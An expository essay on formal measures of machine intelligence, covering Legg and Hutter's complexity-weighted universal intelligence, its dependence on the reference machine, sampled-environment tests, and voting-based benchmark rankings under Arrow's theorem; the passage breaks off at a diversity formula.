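# Can Intelligence Be Measured Without Modelling the Environment? What a Record of Agents' Choices Can and Cannot Show

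## What does it mean to compare agents without looking inside their environments?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a rat in a maze or a person at a slot machine. Anyone who wants to know which of two agents is more intelligent will probably start by giving both the same tasks and comparing the results. Psychologists do this with people, then compare each person's score with everyone else's. That last step is harder with machines because, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) remark, it is not clear which machines should go into the average. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted instead an absolute measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots. They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and summarised them as a general ability to achieve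 goals in many different environments.

An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game, a maze or a slot machine. To compare agents across several environments, we have to decide how much each result counts. The natural way to decide is to find out something about the environments, such as how complicated or how hard they are. This can take a lot of work, and no computer program can calculate the best-known measure of complexity in general. A black-box comparison avoids this step. We run both agents and record what they choose and what they earn, without using any description of how the environments work. Can we compare agents this way? If so, what do we have to assume in place of the missing description, and what do we fail to learn about the agents?

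### Agents, environments and two coins

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In Legg and Hutter's version, the agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a reward (a number from 0 to 1), and the agent responds with an action. The setup uses rewards because a machine may not understand an explanation of the goal. Dog trainers use food for the same reason. Legg and Hutter admit that this has a drawback, because an agent that earns nothing may have failed at the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

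The history is the sequence of observations, rewards and actions so far, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots$ Formally, an agent is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions if it sometimes picks at random. The environment is a function from histories to probabilities of the next observation and reward. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) uses a stricter version in which the same history always leads to the same next step. In one of its examples, a single-player video game, the buttons are the actions, the picture on the screen is the observation, and the change in the displayed score is the reward.

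An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it would do after every possible history. Mathematically, the policy and the agent are the same thing, but the separate word is a useful reminder that the rule also covers histories that never happen.

Legg and Hutter illustrate all this with what they call the Two Coins Game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show: 0, 1 or 2. A right guess wins both coins, so the reward is 1 (a dollar); a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action and the number of heads is the observation. If each coin lands heads with probability $p$, then two heads come up with probability $p^2$, one head with probability $2p(1-p)$ and no heads with probability $(1-p)^2$. Here is what each guess earns per round, on average:

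| Guess | Fair coins | Coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Suppose one player always guesses 1, while a second counts heads and adapts, as Legg and Hutter suggest a more complex agent might. A simple way to adapt is to guess 1 in the first round and afterwards treat the share of heads so far as if it were $p$. This means guessing 1 while the share is between one third and two thirds, 2 when it is higher and 0 when it is lower.

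On fair coins the constant guesser and the counter are nearly impossible to tell apart. A run of luck in the first few rounds sometimes leads the counter to guess badly, but it loses only about one point this way, however long the game goes on. After 100 rounds the constant guesser has 50 points on average and the counter about 49, while chance typically moves either total by 5. On the biased coins the constant guesser averages 32 points in 100 rounds and the counter about 63.

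These averages are close to what the theory calls value, the expected total reward of a given agent in a given environment:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ the environment and $r_i$ the reward in round $i$. The sum runs forever, which is awkward, since in an endless coin game both players would end up with infinitely many dollars. Legg and Hutter get rid of the problem by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1 (a coin game that stops after 100 rounds and pays a cent each time would qualify). Alexander asks only that the total converge.

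How much late rewards count can decide which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring, at 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 a round from then on. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Someone has to choose how to weight late rewards before either agent acts, and in Legg and Hutter's scheme that choice is built into how the environment gives out reward.

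### What an experimenter can know about an environment

As Legg and Hutter say, the framework describes only the roles of agent and environment and leaves open how either works. That is why a black-box comparison is conceivable.

Suppose the coin game is sealed in a box with three buttons, a window and a slot that pays out. An experimenter who can run the box and read the score can make a black-box comparison. She has both players play the game and finds that one earned 63 and the other 32. She then knows which player did better, but not whether 63 is close to the best possible score or a third player would have doubled it, nor whether the game is a serious test. She might not even need the scores. Alexander observes that one could state his own way of comparing agents without saying what an environment is, provided there is a fact of the matter about which agent outperforms the other.

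Suppose the manufacturer labels the box with its complexity or difficulty. The experimenter can use the label to compare this box with others and give some boxes more weight, though it doesn't help with the guessing. Legg and Hutter's measure requires such a label for every environment.

If she knows how the box works, including that the coins land heads 80% of the time, she doesn't need her instruments. She can calculate that guessing 2 is best, that no player will average more than 64 in 100 rounds, and what any player whose rule she knows would earn, including players that nobody has ever run. Even this doesn't quite give her the label, because she has only one description of the box, and there may always be a shorter one.

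### What she can write down about an agent

The thinnest of the usual records is a record of scores: for each agent and each environment, the total reward and nothing else. Let one player always guess 0 and another always guess 2. On fair coins both average 25 points in 100 rounds, so their scores look alike, although the two never once make the same guess. On the biased coins they would average 4 and 64. (A comparison can throw away still more and keep only who won. Alexander does this, and a win by 10,000 then counts for exactly as much as a win by 0.00001. He defends it on the ground that one can multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without changing anything else about it.)

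A record of choices contains the actions an agent took and the observations that came before them. After one round, it distinguishes the player who always guesses 0 from the one who always guesses 2. It may well not distinguish the player who always guesses 1 from the counter. If five rounds come up with 1, 1, 1, 2 and 0 heads, the share of heads never leaves the middle third before a guess, so the counter also guesses 1 every time, and both players score 3. Had the third round also shown two heads, the counter would have seen six heads in eight tosses before the fifth round, and would have guessed 2.

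An agent's policy includes what it would have done had the results been different. Ten rounds of the game have 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences of results, and the policy specifies a response to each, but a single ten-round game follows only one. Alexander proves that this gap between the policy and the record of play exists in every environment of his chance-free kind. For any agent, another agent can make the same moves and earn the same total while ignoring everything it observes, because it plays back a list of moves recorded from one run of the first agent. He concludes that no single environment can serve as a measure of intelligence, since the best performer in it would tie with an agent that reacts to nothing.

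Even if we knew an agent's complete policy, we would not know what goes on inside the agent. A program could compute its answers or, in principle, look up the same answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter (2007) acknowledge in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that critics can raise this objection to any test that considers only outward behaviour, as most tests do.

### Complex is one thing, difficult is another

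The usual candidate for the label on the box is Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces an object. In symbols,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\},$$

where $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ and $\mathcal{U}$ is the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros. It is very long, but a tiny program prints it by going round a loop a trillion times, so its complexity is low. For a trillion digits with no pattern there is generally no program much shorter than the string itself.

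The computer $\mathcal{U}$ is the reference machine (one can equally think of it as a programming language), and the number of bits depends on which one we pick. A language could, for example, have a one-letter command for a particular patternless string. But any general-purpose machine can run programs written for any other if we first give it a translator, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the translator, whatever the string. This hardly matters for long strings but matters a lot for short ones. If the translator takes 500 bits, the number of bits can differ by hundreds between two machines for a string that one of them prints with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter concede that two agents can swap places in their ranking when the reference machine changes.

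The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that does what the environment does. The fair coin game and the 80% game are about equally complex, since their programs differ by one short number. If the coins instead land heads with probability 0.800 followed by a thousand random digits, the program has to contain those digits, which takes about 3,300 more bits, but no player would ever notice the difference. The best guess is still 2, it still earns about 0.64, and the counter finds it just as fast. Legg and Hutter give a more extreme example, an environment with arbitrarily complex relations between actions and observations in which the reward is always at its maximum, so even an agent that does nothing plays it perfectly.

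So difficulty has to mean something else. Legg and Hutter suggest calling a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, formalizes this by defining the difficulty of an environment as the complexity of the simplest policy that gets the best possible result. He shows that this difficulty exceeds the complexity of the environment by at most a constant plus the few bits needed to state how long the game lasts, because a policy can contain a copy of the environment, try everything out in simulation and pick whatever works best. There is no bound in the other direction, since an environment whose reward is always maximal can be arbitrarily complex and the simplest policy will still be optimal.

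I'd be careful with that result, because the definition counts the program's length but not its running time. The rules of chess are short, so a short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but the search would take longer than a human lifetime.

A password is the clearest example of an environment that is both complex and hard. Suppose a box gives a reward of 1 only if the agent presses left and right in one particular random order, twenty presses long, and gives no feedback until the end. Each press adds about one bit to the description of the box, and a blind guesser has one chance in 1,048,576. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a similar box, called a "combination lock", in which a wrong press ends the attempt immediately. A blind guesser still has to get every press right in a single attempt. But a learner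 that can see and remember where each attempt ended learns one more correct press from each failure and needs at most 21 attempts, even though the description of the box has barely changed. If the password is "left" twenty times, the box is simple and a very simple policy opens it, but the blind guesser's chances are the same as before. An estimate of a box's difficulty based on scores therefore depends partly on which agents have tried to open it.

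One of Alexander's trivial environments gives a reward of 0 for every action and always shows the same observation. It has almost no complexity, and every policy is optimal in it. If a blind guesser makes a thousand attempts in this environment and a thousand at the random-password box, the two records will be identical more than 99.9% of the time, each showing a thousand attempts and no reward.

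## Why did the first general measure weight environments by their complexity?

Legg and Hutter wanted one score that covered every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they could not take a plain average. Equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Legg and Hutter therefore had to give some environments more weight than others, and they chose to favour the simple ones.

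### What goes wrong with a plain average

An experimenter could get around the infinity by settling for a finite set of environments. A plain average then exists, but it may tell her nothing. Consider a box with two buttons that pays either 0 or 1 for a single press. There are four ways to assign the rewards:

| Box | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
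| D | 1 | 1 |

An agent that presses left earns 1 in two of the four boxes, so it averages 0.5. Every other agent also averages 0.5, including one that presses right and one that tosses a coin.

If every box keeps the same rewards for both presses, a clever agent can use the first press to choose the second. Suppose it starts with left, stays with left if that pays and switches to right if it doesn't. Its second press then earns 1 in every box except A, an average of 0.75, while an agent that always presses left still averages 0.5. But if a box may also change its rewards between presses, there are 4 × 4 = 16 boxes. Whatever happened on the first press, all four assignments of rewards come up equally often for the second, so the clever agent's second press averages only 0.5.

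Mathematicians call this kind of result a no-free-lunch theorem, after one that Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 about optimization algorithms. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents. His environments are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He assumes that a machine never returns to a state it has left, and that all machines with the same number of states are given equal weight and spread their reward over time in the same way. Under those assumptions, every agent gets the same score, the average of all possible rewards.

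The proof pairs up machines that are identical except for the reward that one action earns in one state. Hibbard assumes that an agent never returns to a state, so until it reaches the state where the machines differ, it has seen exactly the same things on both and must behave the same way on both. It can't steer towards the better reward, and each possible reward comes up equally often over the whole collection. The four boxes that never change their rewards break this assumption, because they are in the same state for both presses, which is why learning helped there. Hibbard thinks the physical universe satisfies the assumption, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the universe from ever repeating a state exactly. He observes that in a collection like the one in the proof, an environment's past carries no information about its future. A useful measure therefore has to give more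 weight to environments whose past does carry such information.

We could avoid averages by calling one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that if all computable environments count, no agent is better than another by this rule. If two agents don't act at random and would at some point respond differently to the same history, some environment leads both to that point and from then on gives the first agent the maximum reward and the second none. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent is better. This is true even if one of them does nothing.

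### Half the weight for every extra bit

Legg and Hutter's measure of an agent $\pi$, which they call its universal intelligence, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments with total reward of at most 1, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$ and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's value there. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Legg and Hutter picked one half because a bit has two possible values. Somebody who wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit would hit on a particular 5-bit program one time in 32. The reference machine must use programs of which none is the beginning of another, and this guarantees that all the weights together add up to at most 1.

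Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Like a scientist, an agent in an unfamiliar environment has observations that fit many hypotheses and needs a way to choose among them. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ = 1 to 4, and its next number is 58. Test-takers lose marks for answering 58 because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

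Legg and Hutter give an example in which the simplest guess is disastrous. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player will say yes. In the 13th round, yes gets the player shot, and a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still want to call the first player more intelligent. They want a measure under which correct use of Occam's razor is rewarded on average, and that happens if simple environments carry more weight than complicated ones.

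This is also why they weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. An agent applies Occam's razor to its hypotheses about the environment, and these cover everything it observes, including what doesn't affect its reward. Difficulty depends instead on how complex a policy has to be to do well in the environment.

Here is a small example. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 8 bits, and two agents, P and Q:

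| Environment | Complexity | Weight | P's value | Q's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

P scores 0.6/4 + 0.1/32 + 0.1/256, or about 0.154, and Q scores about 0.132. P scores higher even though Q does far better in two of the three environments and has a plain average of 0.73 to P's 0.27. P's small advantage in the first environment adds 0.05 points to its lead, while Q's much larger advantages in the other two subtract only 0.025 and 0.003.

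Nobody can calculate the full infinite sum, but Legg and Hutter try to show that it would put simple agents in a sensible order. They rank a basic learner above an agent that acts at random. The learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, picks the best action 90% of the time and experiments the rest of the time. It also outranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue is very good in one fairly complex environment and useless in the simplest ones. If an environment rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, the basic learner never discovers this, because its table doesn't include its own last action. A version with a longer memory does. Neither version will climb a playground slide, except by accident, if resting at the bottom gives a small reward now and climbing gives none until the ride down. An agent has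 to look two steps ahead to do that. Legg and Hutter argue that each of these improvements raises the score in general. That seems likely, but they don't prove it, and an agent with a larger table needs more time to fill it.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, scores highest on the measure. It considers every computable environment, starts with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, revises them as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

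### The complexity that nobody can compute

The most obvious objection is that $K$ is not computable, so nobody can calculate any agent's score exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, which need not also serve as a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. Redefining "random" as "passes these tests" would be a mistake, because someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all.

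For an actual test, they suggest replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time, such as Levin's, which is roughly the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. This makes complexity computable and fits the intuition that a short program that runs for a billion years isn't very simple. Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure for his C-Test, a set of letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. Even so, Legg and Veness (2011) report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-Test meant running more than two trillion programs.

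### Too much credit for easy questions

The example of P and Q also shows a second problem. Hibbard notes that whatever reference machine we use, a finite number of environments determines all but a sliver of an agent's score. A few lucky moves early on in very simple environments can give a mediocre agent a lead that a better agent will never make up in the complicated ones, where there is less weight to win. He argues that Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor in the wrong place. If programs were answers, we should indeed prefer the short ones. In an intelligence test they are the questions, and longer programs tend to be harder questions, which arguably deserve more credit. (His reviewers apparently disliked this point. In the shorter version that Hibbard published in 2009, he introduces it as one they had discouraged.)

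Hibbard himself gives most of the answer. If there are infinitely many environments and the weights have a finite total, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity increases, whatever scheme we choose. And if we think of a weight as the probability of meeting an environment, it is reasonable to give more weight to short programs, because they turn up more often in random strings of bits. But these reasons don't explain why the weights shrink as fast as they do. We could give the first thousand environments equal weight and start the decline after that.

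### Whose bits?

The most serious objection is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine. If we switch to a machine on which the first environment in the example takes 8 bits to describe and the third takes 2, P's score drops to about 0.030 and Q's rises to about 0.255. Q is now far ahead, although neither the agents nor the environments have changed.

Changing machines can add no more than a fixed number of bits to any environment's complexity, but even a few bits can change its weight a lot, because the weight is an exponential function of the complexity. If the translator between two machines is 6 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of 64. If it is 500 bits long, the factor can be about 3 × 10^150.

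Hibbard proved that for any environment $\mu$ and any small positive number $\varepsilon$, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score lies between $V_\mu^\pi/2$ and $V_\mu^\pi/2 + \varepsilon$. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces $\mu$, which gives $\mu$ a weight of one half, and every program for an ordinary machine must begin with a long string of zeros. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together weigh at most 1/2048. If $\mu$ is the biased coin game, an agent's universal intelligence score then depends almost entirely on how well it guesses coin flips.

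The same trick can reverse almost any ranking. If two agents would respond differently to at least one history, there is an environment that rewards only the first agent from that point on, and another that rewards only the second. Giving either environment half the total weight puts the agent it rewards ahead.

Leike and Hutter examine AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible. They use a slightly wider class of environments and explicit weights for early and late rewards, but the score is still a weighted sum of values. Their first bad machine works when only the first $m$ rounds count. On this machine, every program begins with $m$ extra bits, and each bit determines whether the two buttons swap places in one of the rounds. All the combinations have equal weight, so whatever an agent presses, the environment in effect receives a random press. Every agent therefore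 gets the same score, as with the sixteen boxes.

Their other construction uses a threat. It starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing left, and an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left but never gives any reward again once it presses right. If AIXI uses a machine that gives this environment a great deal of weight, it will keep pressing left for as long as it expects this to earn more than some tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible reward. It never learns whether the threat is real, because an agent that always presses left sees the same thing either way.

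Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its reference machine differs from the one used to compute the score. They also show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. Equal scores can also mislead. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* argues that on a certain machine two agents both score exactly 0, although one in some sense strictly outperforms the other.

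Legg and Hutter had seen part of this coming. Their defence is that people should use a simple reference machine, for example one with few internal states and symbols. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and that natural choices of machine would leave the order of their simple learners much the same. The theorems don't refute this. Hibbard and Leike and Hutter prove that bad machines exist, and Leike and Hutter themselves call theirs unnatural. (On the machine that scrambles the buttons, for instance, no program is shorter than $m$ bits.)

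Nobody has managed to define "natural". Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random between machines, with a move more likely when the translator is short, and asked where one would spend most of the time. That question has no stable answer. One could instead require short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and short translators might not be enough anyway. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, the machine with the threat can run an ordinary machine's programs with only ten extra bits. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends on the length of the policy's program, and the program for "always press left" is very short.

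### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness took the practical route. They picked one simple machine and looked at whether the scores made sense.

Their method gets rid of the need to calculate any complexities. They generate a program by choosing its bits at random until the program is complete, run it as an environment, let the agent interact with it once, and record the total reward. They do this $N$ times and take a plain average:

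$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{\hat{V}_1 + \hat{V}_2 + \dots + \hat{V}_N}{N}.$$

Here $\hat{V}_i$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ received from the $i$-th random program. The formula contains no weights because the random draw already favours shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being drawn.

We can check this on P and Q. Suppose a dispenser hands out the first environment a quarter of the time, the second once in 32 draws, the third once in 256, and otherwise an empty box that gives no reward. In 256 draws, we would expect the first environment 64 times, the second 8 times and the third once. P's average would be (64 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1)/256, or about 0.154, and Q's would be about 0.132. These are the same scores as before, but the experimenter didn't need to know any environment's complexity.

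In the real test, several programs can produce the same environment, and each adds to that environment's weight, though the shortest adds the most. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they never learn the complexity of any environment in their test, only the length of one program that produces it.

They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. Each program takes the agent's recent actions as input and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. No general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. They also ran every program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

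Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. The simplest acted at random, and the next, Freq, tracked each action's average reward but ignored its observations. Then came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring: Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate. The last was MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. Legg and Veness searched for the best settings for each agent and drew 10,000 programs per test, except in tests of MC-AIXI, which is slow. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, scores rose in the order listed here, from the random agent to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter trials all the scores fell and MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because its more elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn.

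Another experiment varied MC-AIXI's planning and memory. More planning consistently raised its score. A longer memory helped up to a point and then seemed to stop helping, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

To test how much their results depended on the machine, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the order of rewards and observations, gave later rewards less weight, and allowed programs more computing time. Some of these changes slowed learning, but the overall results stayed the same, which is mildly encouraging. But all these machines are versions of BF, and Hibbard's machines are nothing like it. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point. They take some comfort in not having searched for a machine that gave sensible results, since BF was the first and only one they tried.

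The sample also contained fewer trivial environments than one might fear. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more, and many of those with thirty or more looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

### A ladder instead of an average

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard proposed a measure without weights. He objected to the credit Legg and Hutter give for easy environments. He also objected that they count rewards from the first step, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges them.

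In Hibbard's alternative, every environment is an opponent in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent produces a 0 or a 1 while the agent tries to predict it. The agent beats an opponent if it is always right after some round, however late that round comes. Hibbard sorts the opponents into levels, and an agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it beats every opponent.

In the version with finite-state machines, level $m$ contains all opponents with at most $m$ internal states. Four opponents have a single state: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the agent's previous guess, and one plays the opposite of that guess. An agent that always guesses 0 beats the first and the copier but loses to the other two, so its intelligence is zero. To reach level 1, an agent can keep a list of the four opponents, predict what the first one on the list would do, and cross off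 every opponent that would have made a different move from the one it saw. The same method works at any level, but the list grows quickly, since there are 256 different rule tables for two states and 46,656 for three. If two agents reach the same level, Hibbard ranks the one that needs fewer rounds higher.

A second version sorts opponents by how much computing time they use. Hibbard had shown earlier that for any computable limit on computing time, some agent beats every opponent that stays within the limit, and some opponent beats every agent that stays within it. So there is always a higher level, and an agent whose computing time has a fairly generous kind of bound always fails at some level. To number the levels, Hibbard had to put the limits in some order, and *Measuring intelligence and growth rate*, which surveys alternatives, describes his method as somewhat arbitrary.

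The ladder resolves both of Hibbard's complaints, but an agent that loses to a single one-state opponent scores zero even if it beats every other opponent. The ladder would also be hard to use in a black-box comparison. Placing an opponent on the right level requires knowing how many states or how much computing time it has, and no finite series of correct guesses proves that an agent will always be right from then on.

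### Has anyone avoided a model?

Legg and Veness's test comes much closer to a black-box comparison. In principle, they could have run every program without looking at it, but in practice they threw out programs that contained no instruction to read or write, and they removed pointless code. They also sorted programs by length and by certain patterns of symbols, but only to save time. Sorting let them draw more programs from the groups where scores varied most, which made the test about four times as efficient. None of this required anyone to understand what a program would do to an agent.

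But they had to choose the language, and that choice determined how often each kind of environment would come up. They explain that a machine based on Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one based on Prolog to those that are easy to describe with logical rules. They also consider a machine that simulates three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that an agent's score would depend more on the kinds of problem it might meet in the real world. Hibbard recommends an ordinary numerical programming language for a similar reason.

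The weights must add up to a finite total and favour environments in which learning from the past helps. The first requirement is easy to meet, because the environments can be listed in any order and given weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The second requires an assumption about what environments are like. Legg and Hutter express this assumption as a weight for each environment, while Legg and Veness express it once, when they choose the language. An experimenter who receives a crate of sealed boxes from a stranger can run the same test and calculate the same kind of average. But unless she knows how the stranger picked the boxes, she has no reason to expect the agent with the higher average to do better on the next crate.

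## Can a finite set of tests rank agents by wins alone?

The experimenter with the crate of sealed boxes could take a vote instead of averaging. She runs both agents in every box, counts each box as one vote for the agent that earned more, and calls the agent with more votes more intelligent. She doesn't need complexities or a reference machine to do this.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote deliberately ignores how large each win was, because the units of reward are arbitrary. If one box gives up to 1 point and another up to 1,000, the second almost entirely determines a plain average, and whoever builds the boxes can give any box that much influence by scaling up its rewards. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, raise the same problem for benchmarks, the collections of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models.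 They add that a common scale doesn't solve it. If points are easier to gain on one task than on another, an average gives more credit for progress on the easier task.

But sometimes we want to know the size of a win. In 100 rounds of the Two Coins Game, the counter loses to the constant guesser by about one point on the fair coins but wins by about 31 on the biased ones. If the experimenter repeats both games until the luck averages out, the vote is a 1–1 tie.

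### Three boxes and no winner

With two agents, a majority vote at least gives a clear answer or a tie. A third agent can spoil this. Suppose three boxes produce these results:

| Box | Highest score | Second | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B in boxes 1 and 3, B beats C in boxes 1 and 2, and C beats A in boxes 2 and 3. Whichever agent the experimenter declares the most intelligent, another agent beats it in two of the three boxes. Condorcet described the same cycle among voters in 1785.

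Cycles also turn up in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked at the results of 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The voters were measures of performance rather than tasks. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5, which was more accurate than GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest of the three and GPT-4 the slowest, while GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers and Qwen1.5 the longest. By two measures to one, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. *Beyond Arrow* searched through sets of three measures and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

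### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer way of counting might avoid the cycle. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has some serious defect. His theorem concerns rules that take each voter's ranking and produce a common one. For agents and environments, the conditions are:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Any results allowed | The rule gives an answer whatever order each environment puts the agents in. |
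| One consistent order | The answer ranks all the agents, possibly with ties but without cycles. |
| Unanimity | If A earns more than B in every environment, A ranks above B. |
| Independence | The order of A and B depends only on how each environment ranks those two, not on how a third agent does. |
| No dictator | There is no single environment whose winner always ranks higher, whatever happens in the others. |

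If there are at least three agents and more than one but finitely many environments, no rule meets all five conditions. With infinitely many environments, some rules do, and Alexander builds his comparison on them. Arrow assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any way, whereas the results that one environment gives for different agents constrain each other in complicated ways. Alexander sees this as a possible loophole but suspects that it would be hard to exploit.

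So a tester has to give up at least one of these conditions. Accepting a dictator means ranking agents by a single environment, where an agent that replays a recording can tie with the best. Giving up unanimity is also unattractive.

Many benchmarks give up independence. They rank agents by win rate, the share of all comparisons with other agents, over all tasks, that an agent wins. This never produces a cycle, but a newcomer can change the order of the agents already there. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks:

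| Number of tasks | Order of three agents | Order after D enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B both win 10 comparisons and C wins 7. Then D enters and loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six. B now has 19 wins and A has 16, so B is ahead, although every task still ranks A, B and C as before. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

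Gordienko and colleagues saw this happen with real models. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude 3 Opus came third. Then they added Llama 2, which was the least accurate but fairly quick, and Claude 3 Opus fell behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found flips like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

We can also restrict which results can occur. Suppose we can line up the agents from most cautious to boldest so that, in every environment, scores peak at one point on the line and fall off on both sides. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent order if the number of voters, here the environments, is odd. Gordienko and colleagues tested this condition and two similar ones on MMLU, with many combinations of models and measures. Majority voting gave a consistent order in about 94% of cases, compared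 with 67% for random rankings. But four of their six measures were variants of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure was 81%.

A tester who relies on this assumes something about the environments. She can check that assumption against her record without looking inside the environments, but only for agents she has already run, and the next agent might not fit anywhere on the line.

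Finally, she can do without a complete ranking. Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for an agent that beats every other one and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every agent outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set. For a black-box comparison, this approach seems to give up the least, because a cycle depends only on the agents in it, while a lead in win rate may depend on which other agents entered. In the example with three boxes, though, the shortlist is the full set of A, B and C.

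### The more varied the tests, the shakier the ranking

Arrow's theorem doesn't tell us how unstable actual benchmarks are. Zhang and Hardt measured this for seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that count wins. They first needed a number for how much the tasks disagree. With $n$ tasks and $m$ models, they define diversity as

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)}.$$

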